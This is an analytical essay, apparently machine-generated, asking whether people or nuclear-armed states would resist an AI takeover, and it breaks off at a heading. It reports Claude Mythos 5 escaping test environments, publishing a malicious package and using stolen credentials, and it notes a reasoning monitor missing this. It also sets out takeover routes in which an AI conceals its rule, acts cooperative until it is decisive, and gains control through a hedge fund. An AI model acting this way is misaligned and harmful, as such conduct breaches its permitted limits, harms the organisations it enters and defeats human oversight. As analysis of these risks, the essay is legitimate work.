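# Would Humans Rebel against an AI Takeover? Popular Revolt, Nuclear-Armed States and the Comparison with the Allies against Nazi Germany

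## What exactly is in dispute?

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems, rather than people, would come to hold decisive control over economies, armed forces and governments. Most researchers who worry about this have in mind misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. There is a large literature on how such a system might arise and how engineers might prevent it, and a smaller, less settled debate about what people would do if a takeover were already under way. Some expect humanity to notice, resist and win, as populations have sometimes overthrown dictators and coalitions have sometimes beaten conquerors. Others answer that people are bad at rebelling, even against rulers and employers they dislike, and that countries that depend on AI will not fight it.

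The dispute is partly about who would resist. Ordinary people can strike, refuse orders, sabotage equipment or take up arms. Governments can cut off trade and electricity or send bombers, and nine of them have nuclear weapons. Someone can consistently think a popular revolt would be hopeless and still expect states to act.

### The exchange on LessWrong

On 3 April 2023 Alexey Turchin, who writes as avturchin, published *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* on LessWrong, a forum where many people concerned with AI risk post essays. The best-known story of extinction by AI relied on nanotechnology, in the form of microscopic robots that copy themselves and build things with atomic precision. Turchin thought many people considered both such machines and a vastly superhuman intelligence unlikely, and the two together even less likely. So he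 asked whether an AI with neither could still kill everyone. He answered that it could, but slowly, and some of the comments discussed what people would be doing in the meantime.

One commenter pointed out that an AI would not have to kill everyone at once. It could weaken civilisation until nobody could threaten it and deal with the survivors later. The reply was that this is riskier for the AI, because people might have time to understand what was happening and rebel before they lost their power.

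The answer was that humans are poor at coordinating and rebelling. Many people already dislike how corporations behave and would like to rebel against them, but can't. Putting a superintelligent AI in charge of every corporation would hardly make rebellion easier. Anyone who challenged the new order would end up isolated and seen as a conspiracy theorist.

The corporate comparison is suggestive but inexact. People who complain about a company usually work for it or buy its goods, and few of them think it will kill them. A population that believed its survival was at stake would have a much stronger motive to rebel. That motive may still not be enough because of the collective action problem, in which a group would gain if everyone acted, but each member does better by leaving the effort and risk to others.

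The defence then conceded that individual people are unlikely to rebel, but argued that large nuclear countries may well oppose an AI if they see it taking other countries or regions. The model would be the Allies against Nazi Germany, not John Connor, the guerrilla leader who fights the machines in the *Terminator* films. Whether the wartime history supports the comparison is a separate question, but moving from individuals to states does change the problem. Resistance would require agreement among a handful of governments rather than millions of strangers, and each government already has an army and a chain of command.

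Two objections followed. The military objection was that a country would have to give up AI in order to oppose it, and that countries which kept using AI heavily would outmanoeuvre any country that did so. The political objection was that legal action to shut AI down gets harder as AI becomes more capable and more essential to American companies. If nobody can assemble a domestic majority to restrict AI today, there is little reason to expect one when the economy depends on it far more.

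As a forecast, the political objection holds only if dependence on AI grows faster than alarm about it. Dependence will probably rise with AI's capabilities, but so might the evidence of danger, and the two push voters and ministers in opposite directions. The military objection also assumes that a country can't fight an AI-run country (a state where AI makes the main decisions, openly or through human figureheads) while keeping AI systems of its own, but it could if it had good reason to trust them.

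The defenders of resistance responded to the political point by arguing that a government might tolerate ordinary AI development, at home and abroad, and still launch an all-out strike if it saw a misaligned AI begin to take over another country. The reply to this, probably the most damaging in the thread, was that when an AI takes over decisions, nobody knows whether it is aligned.

The commenter gave the example of a secretive hedge fund run by an AI. The fund buys up companies and uses its shareholder votes to hand more and more of their decisions to AI. The decisions improve and the share prices rise. It's hard to imagine a lawmaker forbidding this, and harder to imagine an air force bombing it. A well-meaning AI and one waiting for a chance to take over would produce the same good quarterly results, so there might never be a visible event to trigger a strike. The other side largely agreed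 that an advanced AI would find ways to gain power without provoking airstrikes. It would appear to cooperate until it had a decisive advantage, and its robots would look like useful factory machinery.

### Why the scenario leaves time to strike back

In Turchin's scenario, an AI takes power in one country, builds a large robotic industry there, and then attacks the rest of humanity. To take power, it relies on persuasion and human helpers. It might advise a figurehead who wins an election, run a system of electronic government, or stage a coup. Turchin doubts that the AI would begin by taking control of nuclear weapons, as in films, because the people in charge of them are cautious and fear hacking. But an AI that governed a nuclear-armed country would also control its arsenal, and any outside power considering intervention would have to weigh the risk of retaliation.

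In Turchin's scenario, the AI starts with a single country because different governments require different methods of takeover. It might act as a secret adviser in North Korea and use a puppet candidate in the United States, but doing both at once would be hard. This creates a natural pause, during which rival AIs might take over other countries. Turchin thought it obvious that nobody anywhere would welcome an AI takeover, so his AI keeps its rule secret.

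A commenter disputed this, pointing out that NetDragon, a Chinese games company, had appointed an AI as chief executive without much outcry. The commenter could imagine a country one day openly having an AI president. One games company is weak evidence about countries, since the company has no police or army and its owners can reverse the appointment. Still, if the commenter is right, the AI has less to hide than Turchin supposed, and discovery would harm it less.

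Once in power, the AI has robots build more robots, some of them humanoid so that they can operate machinery designed for people. Chip factories are the main difficulty. Turchin's guess is that the work may take around a year, and he thinks this is when the AI-run country is most exposed to attack from outside, for several reasons:

- Ordinary robotic industry is visible, and others could attack it before it was complete.
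- The AI still needs a steady supply of electricity, and for the time being it needs people to keep that supply running.
- Its computing sits in a few data centres, which airstrikes, sabotage, kill switches or power cuts could disable.

Nanotechnology would remove all of these weaknesses. In the nanotechnology scenario, which Turchin was trying not to rely on, preparation takes weeks, the first machines copy themselves within days, and nobody sees anything until the end.

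He gives no derivation for the year, and it is hard to reconcile with his other requirement, that the robotic industry grow to a size comparable to the whole world economy. If the AI could turn all of its country's industry over to robots on the first day, a country with a quarter of the world's output would need two doublings to match the world. To do that in a year, it would have to double every six months. A country with one per cent would need nearly seven doublings, or one about every eight weeks, which is very fast for anything involving mines and chip factories. If each doubling took a year instead, the smaller country would be exposed for more than six years. So the length of the window depends heavily on which country goes first and how quickly robots can build robots, and a single year looks closer to the short end for most countries.

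The window closes when the AI can do without people. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, described that threshold to Collier in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, an interview for the magazine *Asterisk*. She calls an AI population self-sufficient when it is connected to factories, mines, chip plants and the robots to run them, and can keep growing without physical or mental work from humans. Her test is whether the AI systems would maintain themselves, keep their power plants running and continue to expand if a plague killed every human. Before that point, an AI that destroyed humanity would soon lose its electricity and stop.

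However, an AI's need for people is a weakness only if they might refuse, and the thread gives a good example of why they might not. When a police officer checks someone's identity and the system shows an arrest warrant, the officer makes the arrest. This requires no robot, and most people with jobs do what they are told. An AI that could issue the instructions and pay the wages might have little trouble during the period when it still depended on people.

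Another commenter doubted that the AI would need secrecy. If it designed a data centre that robots could maintain, companies would happily buy and sell it and help with whatever parts the AI couldn't yet do. The robot part of the economy would outgrow the human part and outbid it for security services, media influence and lobbying. When it eventually expanded onto land that people were using, the process might resemble a war less than the enclosures in early modern England, when landowners fenced off fields that villagers had farmed in common. On this account, people would be able to resist for years but would see no reason to.

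### Sudden and gradual takeover

By this stage the two sides were partly talking about different events. A coalition of nuclear powers makes most sense as a response to a seizure that outsiders can see, but the hedge fund and landlord cases involve no seizure.

In a sudden takeover, AI systems seize control in one short, hostile move. The nanotechnology story is the extreme case. In a gradual takeover, AI systems gain decisive control over economies, armed forces and governments step by step, and people hand much of it to them. Turchin's scenario combines the two, with a concealed seizure of one country, a slow build-up and a violent end.

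The wiki of AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, explains the reasoning behind the gradual kind in *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). On this argument, AI systems become much better than humans at making decisions, so people hand them most decisions wherever competence matters. The systems also gain decisions that nobody meant to give them, because their skill lets them manipulate situations. If they make most decisions, humans lose control of the future. Human control of a car, for example, may soon be a disadvantage and therefore rare, and the same could happen wherever people now use judgement.

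The argument is weakest where it infers that whoever makes the decisions holds control. The owner of a business can leave nearly every decision to a manager and remain in charge, as long as she can judge the results and dismiss him. So the argument also needs the claim that people would lose one of these abilities or never care to use them.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback, made much of that further claim in *What failure looks like* (2019), an early statement of the gradual view. He thought the usual picture, of a malicious AI that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone, was probably wrong. In the first half of his account, the trouble comes from measurement. It is easier to train a system to lower the number of reported crimes than to make people safe, and easier to train one to persuade people than to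 help them find out what is true. As such systems take over more of the economy and government, the measured numbers improve but drift further from what people actually wanted. For a while people really do get richer, and thoughtful observers can't agree on whether anything is wrong. Some states may try to slow the process, but they fall behind economically and militarily. The doubters on LessWrong raised the same objection four years later against a coalition of nuclear powers.

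The second half concerns systems that come to seek influence for its own sake and behave well because good behaviour earns them more of it. Christiano expected this to end abruptly, with a war, natural disaster or other shock setting off failures in many automated systems at once, when society can no longer manage without them. He also worried that people might not respond without a clear warning shot, an incident that reveals a danger while there is still time to act. If engineers are good at catching small failures, there may be no medium-sized ones to provide that warning.

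A sudden AI takeover would be unmistakable, but people would have little or no time to resist it. A gradual one might give them years, but without a clear beginning or an enemy that everyone could identify. A rebellion, popular or military, is therefore most plausible in cases in between, where the AI moves slowly enough for people to respond and visibly enough for them to want to.

The question matters in late 2026 because companies and governments are already giving AI agents real work and decisions, while the people who build those agents publicly disagree about how well anyone controls them. Human workers still run the mines, power stations and chip factories that every AI depends on, so a resistance that began soon would have leverage.

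### What resistance would need

Any successful resistance needs recognition, willingness, coordination and means. The dispute on LessWrong touched on all four, but nobody separated them, and much of the confusion came from people answering a doubt about one with a point about another.

Recognition means that enough people, or the right officials, understand that control is passing to AI and that this is dangerous. The hedge fund case is one reason to doubt that recognition will happen, and the remark that nobody can tell whether an AI is aligned when it takes over decisions is another.

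People can see the danger of AI clearly and still be unwilling to resist it, because they prefer the salary, cheap goods or military advantage it brings. A government that knows its AI systems are untrustworthy may keep them anyway if it thinks a rival will keep its own.

The first doubter had coordination in mind. Millions of people may each be willing to act and still do nothing, because none of them can count on the rest. If states act instead, fewer parties must agree, but each government may still prefer that another one take the risk of striking a nuclear-armed opponent.

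Means are whatever would stop the AI. For workers that is mostly the ability to withhold labour the AI can't replace, and for states it includes the ability to destroy data centres and their electricity supply. Turchin's year of robot-building matters mainly because people still have both during it. Means can run out while the other three are still taking shape. A population that understood, agreed and organised only after the AI had become self-sufficient could no longer stop it by striking and would have to rely on force alone.

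## Would people recognise a gradual takeover in time?

An invasion starts at a particular time and place, and most of the world learns of it within hours. A gradual takeover would be harder to recognise, because control would pass to AI systems through purchases, contracts, appointments and software updates. Most of these would be legal and many would be popular, so someone looking for signs of a takeover could examine each one and find nothing wrong with it.

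The critical point for resistance would also come well before any catastrophe, and nobody would know at the time that it had passed. It is the point at which AI systems are so well established that attempts to dislodge them begin to fail, perhaps only narrowly. A campaign to restrict them would face a better-funded opposing campaign, a lawsuit would face better lawyers, and a boycott would collapse because the boycotted goods were cheaper.

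An official who suspected a takeover would have a stronger personal incentive to wait than to act. If she shut down a useful system by mistake, the harm would be visible and she would have to answer for it, while waiting for better evidence would look responsible until it became clear that she should have acted. Most people in that position would order an inquiry rather than a shutdown.

### The hedge fund, one step at a time

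The AI-run hedge fund from the LessWrong exchange is a useful test because every step in it is ordinary. It begins when a fund lets an AI choose its investments, as funds already do. Parekh's *AI: A Generative AI Hedge Fund on the field* quotes a press report on Abundance, a Californian firm that has AI run stock-picking strategies alone and ultimately aims to have it run the entire fund. Clients who dislike the idea can take their money elsewhere, and nobody else has much reason to care.

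Next, the fund buys shares and votes them. American law requires an investor who passes five per cent of a listed company's voting shares to disclose the holding, and competition authorities review large mergers. These rules concern ownership and market power, and they apply in the same way whether a person or a program decided how to vote.

Then the fund buys whole companies and hands their decisions to AI. Human investors already do something similar. Wilkins's *A Billionaire Is Buying Entire Businesses* describes how the technology investor Elad Gil buys businesses and converts them to run with AI, and compares this with private equity, which many people already resent. Workers who lost their jobs would object. A lawmaker might notice that Delaware, where most large American companies are registered, requires every director to be a natural person. But human directors can meet once a month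 and approve whatever the AI recommends.

After that, people check less. *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the next fifteen years, gives a plausible account of how this could happen. At first, experts and managers closely monitor the automated parts of a business and correct errors. Soon most of that management is automated too, people make only the high-level decisions, and many firms whose leaders are slow to adopt the technology go out of business. The story is fiction and so isn't evidence, but it illustrates how people relax their checks after a long run of good results, when further checking looks most like a waste of money.

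Finally, other funds copy the method, and together they own power companies, arms manufacturers and newspapers. A lawmaker would probably object at this stage, since governments already screen foreign buyers of such firms. But a domestic fund with a human chairman would pass the current screening.

So people are most likely to object when workers lose their jobs and when the fund reaches industries that matter to national security. These would not be objections to an AI takeover, but a law that protected jobs, or required human engineers to control the electricity grid, would slow one even if that wasn't its purpose. However, the fund could easily meet these complaints without giving up control, for example by offering generous severance pay or appointing a respected former general to its board.

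The fund's good results shouldn't reassure anyone either, since a patient misaligned AI would produce them too. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the fund has such an AI. Good results are equally likely with or without one, so by Bayes' rule the chance is still 5 per cent after twenty good quarters in a row, though most people would be much more relaxed by then.

In theory, a 5 per cent chance of a takeover could be enough to justify closing the fund. Closing it would be worthwhile if a takeover were more than nineteen times as bad as closing a harmless fund by mistake, and the permanent loss of human control is surely worse than that. But by the same reasoning, the lawmaker would have to propose shutting down every capable AI system about which she had the same doubt. That would mean shutting down much of the economy because of a suspicion she thought was probably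 wrong.

People also start from different assumptions about AI. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes believes that keeping AI under human control would be an unprecedented global challenge, if it is possible at all. In *Will almost all future companies eventually be founded and run by autonomous AIs?* (2026), he observes that many others think AI will naturally remain a tool, or that ordinary regulation and civil society can keep it one. Someone with that view would see the last stage of the hedge fund story as a very rich owner using a very good tool.

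### Would people put up with it?

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting and is more optimistic about AI than most people concerned with its risks, expects people to see much of a gradual takeover happening and tolerate it. In April 2024 he wrote that he thought it more likely that no single AI would ever be strong enough to overthrow the world's governments by surprise. In a LessWrong discussion he described a slower alternative, in which human influence would decline through something like ordinary cultural drift. This would be frightening because no individual controls it, but it would happen in the open and from banal motives.

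Another participant asked why people who can see AI systems acquiring money and power wouldn't train competing systems that keep none of it for themselves. Barnett replied that they would try at first, but he doubts that anyone can build an AI that wants exactly what its owners want. People have limited patience and don't insist on perfection, so he expects them to decide at some point that they have done enough work on the problem and use the AI they have, because even a slightly power-seeking AI would benefit them greatly. He thinks they may well pass laws to slow AI development, but he doesn't expect them to support a complete halt. AI systems might later become legal persons, and then replacing them would violate their rights.

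The critic thought this underrated how people would react. The critic expected various governments to find it unacceptable to build, very quickly, hugely powerful agents that neither citizens nor leaders controlled. The public would be justifiably alarmed by powerful AI systems that clearly had long-term aims of their own, and people would not sign away most of the world's resources. The critic could imagine a much smaller bargain, in which AI systems that had behaved well received between 2 and 10 per cent of the shares in the company that made them.

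Barnett agreed with both predictions about alarm. He expected people to try to slow advanced AI even without activists' help, and this was a major reason he disliked campaigns for a pause, because he wants autonomous AI to arrive sooner. So the two mostly disagreed about what would happen after people had objected and won some delay.

The critic thought any loss of control would be roughly a one-time cut, while Barnett thought it would compound. People who gave up 10 per cent of their control once would keep 90 per cent, but if they gave up 2 per cent of what remained every year, they would have about half left after 34 years and about 13 per cent after a century. No single year's loss would be large enough to start a revolt over. No statistical office publishes the human share of control, so a voter would have to guess at it from things like who owns the companies and who writes the laws.

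Engineering would partly determine whether the loss compounds. The critic hoped that mostly aligned AI systems could help people align the next ones, so that a few years of slower development would help a great deal. The drift may stop if that works, but if each generation inherits a little of the last one's misalignment and adds some of its own, Barnett is right that even a popular and successful slowdown only postpones the result.

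Barnett also doubts that the result would be bad. In a January 2025 comment on Kulveit's *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which concerns existential risks from incremental AI development, he compared humanity to the aristocracy, whose influence declined with the industrial revolution and whose decline few people now regret. The comparison has an obvious weakness, because the people who displaced the aristocracy also needed food, clean air and public order, and machines might need none of them. But it shows that people won't always resist a takeover they recognise, since someone who shares Barnett's view could understand what was happening and welcome it.

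### Warning signs

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that AI systems could defeat all of humanity if they worked together. He expected some warning signs but doubted that people could use them to stop the danger early. He compared this to civil wars and revolutions, which also have warning signs, and in which people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to coordinate and win.

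In this comparison the AI systems are the rebels. They mostly avoid isolated, hopeless attacks and behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. A few cause trouble too early, but people keep using AI.

One reader argued that the comparison could also run the other way, with people going from not fighting to fighting when they saw the signs. They would have a better reason to unite than the parties to a civil war, who have competing interests, because an AI takeover would be bad for virtually everyone. The reader did not consider this a strong objection, given humanity's uneven record on global problems. Another reader argued that what people really want to avoid is losing, especially without a fight, so warnings should lead them to prepare a defence or strike first.

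Both objections apply to a takeover that people have already recognised. Until they recognise it, their interests do compete. The fund's shareholders are making money, its customers are paying less, and a government that has put AI in its armed forces believes it is safer than before. They would have a common interest in stopping a takeover, but someone would first have to convince them that one was happening, and some would have to give up a lot on that person's word.

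Joe Carlsmith, also of Open Philanthropy, put a number on the chance that people would fail to correct the problem. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he made public in April 2021, he divided the danger up to 2070 into six steps and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI systems that plan and act strategically | 65% |
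| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% |
| This grows until AI has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to about 5 per cent. The fifth step concerns correction, and Carlsmith gave people a 60 per cent chance of getting the problem under control even after misaligned systems had done a trillion dollars of damage. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Doubling the fifth figure from 40 to 80 per cent would bring the total to about 10 per cent, but changes to the other steps could do the same.

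These are one careful person's judgements from before ChatGPT existed, and there were no past AI takeovers to base them on. The report is still useful for how it divides the problem. Carlsmith's 60 per cent applies to a world that has just suffered one of the most expensive disasters in history, where the threat would be fairly easy to recognise. The hedge fund does no damage until very late, so the figure is probably too hopeful for a case like that.

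### The incidents of 2026

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. They had then reached the internal systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began searching the records of its own cybersecurity tests for anything similar.

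Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. In each case Anthropic had asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of information and told it that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public repository. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.

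The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and the two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed. For months nobody knew that AI systems had broken into real organisations, not even Anthropic, which held a complete written record of what they had done. It went looking only because a competitor had admitted something similar.

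Anthropic took longer to work out what the incidents meant. In July it judged them closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, because the models' written reasoning kept describing the real internet as part of the exercise. On 9 September it withdrew that interpretation. Its researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from various points in the record, with edits that made it clearer that the systems were real. The edits made little difference to the model's behaviour until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that were shown the same computer outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to take them as signs of a real system. The company now thought the model had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue the task, and had been reckless about harm. Anthropic admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs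 based on what the model said.

It also tested whether automated monitors that read a model's reasoning would have caught the behaviour. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

None of this was an attempted takeover. Anthropic found no sign of models working together, pursuing aims beyond the task or trying to conceal anything, and one model stopped when it realised that its target was real. But Anthropic still took six weeks to change its mind about whether its own system had misbehaved, even though it had the full record, could rerun the model and examine its internal workings, and the model wasn't hiding anything. That is worrying because a legislature would have much less evidence, and a foreign government trying to identify an attacker would have even less.

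The response was more encouraging, up to a point. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began looking. It later gave METR, an independent AI evaluator, wide access to its records and staff, and set out changes to its practices in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). That post also mentions a separate case, which the UK's AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. In the following weeks, Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during testing.

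Politicians also reacted quickly. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported calls for regulation. On 10 August House Democrats wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic and called for Congress to hold hearings (Rozen, 2026, *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents*). The letter to OpenAI had 29 signatures and the one to Anthropic had 22 (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*), so at most 51 of the 435 members of the House signed, all of them Democrats. The signatories asked how the agents had escaped and how closely anyone had been watching, since Reuters had reported that monitoring was off during some earlier OpenAI tests. In late September Toh (2026) argued in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents* that the government should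 examine the failures across the whole system with a view to meaningful regulation.

Members of Congress were demanding explanations within three weeks of the first disclosure, which is fast. But they were asking for information, which had to come from the companies. On the larger question of whether to slow AI development, rivalry between states became an obstacle almost at once. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that some leaders of the AI companies themselves called for a slowdown so that regulation could catch up, and that President Trump pushed back on the grounds that China would gain an advantage.

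The incidents are an easier test of recognition than a real takeover would be, because the AI systems left honest records and the companies chose to publish. Systems trying to gain power would presumably interfere with the records, and a company that had handed its decisions to AI might not publish. In another respect the test was too hard, because the damage was small and technical, and people can't be expected to mobilise over a stolen database password. Karnofsky predicted that scattered incidents followed by continued use would precede a takeover, but one would equally expect this pattern if AI is merely unreliable and no takeover is coming.

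### What the public thinks

Americans were worried about AI both before and after the incidents. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 64 per cent thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly (76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans), while 8 per cent thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

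These figures show no clear effect of the summer's news about rogue AI agents. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63 per cent already answered "too quickly" in a survey from 17 to 23 February, five months before OpenAI's disclosure. The two polls aren't strictly comparable, since 16 per cent of Pew's respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in the September poll gave a view. Among people who gave a view, the share worried about speed was about 75 per cent in February and 65 per cent in September. Some of that fall probably comes from unsure people choosing "about right" when they have to pick an answer.

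Asking people whether AI is moving too fast may not detect growing alarm, because someone who already thinks so will give the same answer after becoming more alarmed. Feelings have certainly grown stronger over a longer period. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that the share of Americans who are angry about AI rose from 19 per cent in late 2024 to 30 per cent in August 2026. In the August survey, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of the risks, while 25 per cent preferred minimal regulation to encourage innovation. Gallup also found that attitudes became less favourable in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults.

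Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, found that people were using AI more even as their opinions of it worsened. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of respondents to the same poll expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In the Rutgers survey, 48 per cent of people who used AI every day were worried about it, compared with half of all Americans. Daily use hardly seems to reassure people, and many seem to keep using AI despite their worries.

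Barnett and his critic could both find support in these polls. The critic expected the public to reject powerful agents that nobody controls, and eight in ten want human control. Barnett expected people to slow AI without stopping it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reaches almost exactly that conclusion from a September poll, in which most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people but wanted only to slow development. The polls don't settle the matter, because it is easy to tell a pollster that human control is very important, and nobody asked these people whether they would accept a lower income, or a weaker army than China's, to keep it.

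They also have no obvious way to turn the opinion into policy. In the September poll, 23 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. A photograph in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) shows a small group with signs outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety. One photograph is weak evidence of a movement's size, but it suggests that only a small fraction of the 64 per cent of American adults who hold this opinion are protesting.

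Some people have campaigned in the other direction. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. Many users were upset, and some described the old model as a friend or a source of support. Users organised online under the slogan "keep4o", and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. Users protested again when the company permanently retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026, although by then, according to OpenAI, only about one user in a thousand chose it each day.

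These people wanted a product back, and many were angry with a company for taking it away without warning. It would be unfair to treat them as future collaborators, since nothing suggests that they would have defended GPT-4o if it had been seizing power stations. But the model was obsolete, a more capable replacement was available at once, and nobody had designed it to recruit defenders. A government that tried to switch off a system during a gradual takeover would be acting against something far more useful, which many more people might love, and would have to justify the decision with evidence that those people had good reason to doubt.

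## Why might people who object still fail to act together?

About eight in ten Americans want the government to keep AI under human control, yet few of them seem to be acting on it. They may not care very much, but people who cared a great deal might be just as passive, because what each person is willing to do depends on what she expects others to do.

People who object to an AI takeover can still fail to act together for two reasons. In a collective action problem, a person stays at home even if she knows that others will act. In an assurance problem, she would join if she were confident that enough others would, but she isn't. Telling people that a million others plan to march helps with an assurance problem, but it may make a collective action problem worse, because the march can probably succeed without any one person.

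### How much difference one person makes

The economist Mancur Olson set out the collective action problem in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argued that people are more tempted to free-ride on others' efforts as their group grows. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) summarizes his argument that small groups therefore coordinate better and large ones need some form of compulsion.

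Tullock (1971), in *The paradox of revolution*, applied the same reasoning to revolts. A successful revolution gives everyone a better government, including the people who spent it in bed. So a self-interested person joins only if

change in the chance of success × her benefit > her cost.

Suppose ten million people might rise against an AI-run government, and one of them thinks every turnout from zero to ten million is equally likely. The chance that her joining decides whether the revolt succeeds is then about one in ten million. If she values success at $10 million, joining is worth about one dollar to her, which is less than she would lose by missing a day's work, even if there were no risk of arrest.

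Believing that the AI would kill her would give a person a much stronger motive to join, but she would still have to multiply it by the same tiny chance that her joining would change the outcome. If she valued success a hundred times as highly, joining would be worth only $100. Apolte (2015) concludes more generally, in *Gordon Tullock's Theory of Dictatorship and Revolution*, that how badly a population fares does not reliably predict how likely it is to overthrow its rulers.

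The result is quite different for a large state. Suppose five of them could form a coalition, and each one that joined would raise the chance of success by 15 percentage points. A state that valued what it would lose in a takeover at $10 trillion should then be willing to spend up to 15 per cent of that, or $1.5 trillion, to join. The citizen should join only if she would give up less than one ten-millionth of what she stands to gain. This is the best theoretical reason to expect states to act where individuals don't, and it supports the people on LessWrong who gave up on popular revolt and put their hopes in nuclear powers. It doesn't guarantee that states will act, since joining might lead to nuclear war, and a fifth state that added only three points to the chance of success would be tempted to leave the job to the other four.

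Tullock thought that people who help overthrow a government usually have something private to gain, such as a post in the next one, so he expected coups by small groups near the top to be much more common than mass risings. In an AI takeover, their equivalents might be generals, ministers and senior engineers at power and computing companies. There are few of them, each can visibly change the outcome, and they could hope to run whatever the AI lost control of.

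Tullock thought it would hardly matter if people were less selfish, because someone who cares about the common good still has almost no effect on it. The philosopher Gregory Kavka argued along the same lines. In *Social Psychology and the Paradox of Revolution*, Tännsjö (2007) argues that they got the arithmetic wrong, because a tiny chance of helping an enormous number of people can be worth a great deal. If the same citizen lived in a country of 100 million people and cared about each of them as much as about herself, joining would be worth $100 million to her, which is one ten-millionth of 100 million benefits of $10 million each. Even if she cared about a stranger only a thousandth as much, joining would be worth about $100,000 to her.

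On these numbers Tännsjö is right, and the collective action problem looks much less serious for people with ordinary concern for others. But the numbers assume that an altruist has no idea how many people will turn out. If she is confident that only a few thousand will join a revolt that needs a million, her chance of deciding the outcome is practically zero, and no realistic amount of altruism makes up for that. Tännsjö accepts that people must not see the attempt as hopeless. So an altruist faces an assurance problem instead, in which her decision to join depends mostly on how many others she expects to join.

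Much of the resistance to a gradual takeover would also consist of firms and people declining to hand things over to AI, rather than marching. Hila describes reliance on AI as a collective action problem, in which each person who stops checking an AI's work saves time but worsens the shared standards of knowledge that everyone depends on. The argument is theoretical, but it could easily apply to the AI-run hedge fund. A company that refused to adopt the fund's methods would bear all the losses from refusing and barely slow the fund down.

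### Waiting for someone else to start

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) studied what happens when people decide whether to act by watching each other. He defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the share of the group she would have to see join before she did. A respectable citizen who fears arrest has a higher threshold than someone with little to lose.

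Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square, each with a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins him, then the person with threshold 2 joins them, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Granovetter then replaced the person whose threshold was 1 with someone whose threshold was 2. The instigator still breaks the window, but nobody joins him, because everyone else needs to see at least two people rioting first. Newspapers would report a mob of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, although 99 of the 100 people are the same.

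A crowd that is eager to act can fail to do so where a more reluctant one succeeds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out that the average threshold in Granovetter's rioting crowd is 49.5, so its members are not very interested in rioting. By contrast, they note, a group with a strong interest in acting together may wait in frustration for someone to throw the first rock. If all 100 people had a threshold of 1, each would join as soon as one other person acted, but nobody would go first.

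The outcome is just as sensitive when the thresholds have no such gaps. Granovetter also modeled crowds of 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around an average of 25. In his model, about 4 people riot if the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is 12, and nearly everyone does if it is 13.

This makes opinion polls a poor guide to whether a population will resist. The polls of 2026 measured how many Americans think AI is developing too quickly, but nobody asked how many strikers they would need to see before they walked out themselves. Even if someone had, ordinary polling error would be large enough to turn a forecast of four rioters into a forecast of a hundred. A real population is probably less finely balanced than the crowd in the square, since people pay more attention to friends and colleagues than to strangers and may change their minds about how much risk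 to take. But these complications don't obviously make the result easier to predict.

### Hidden opinions

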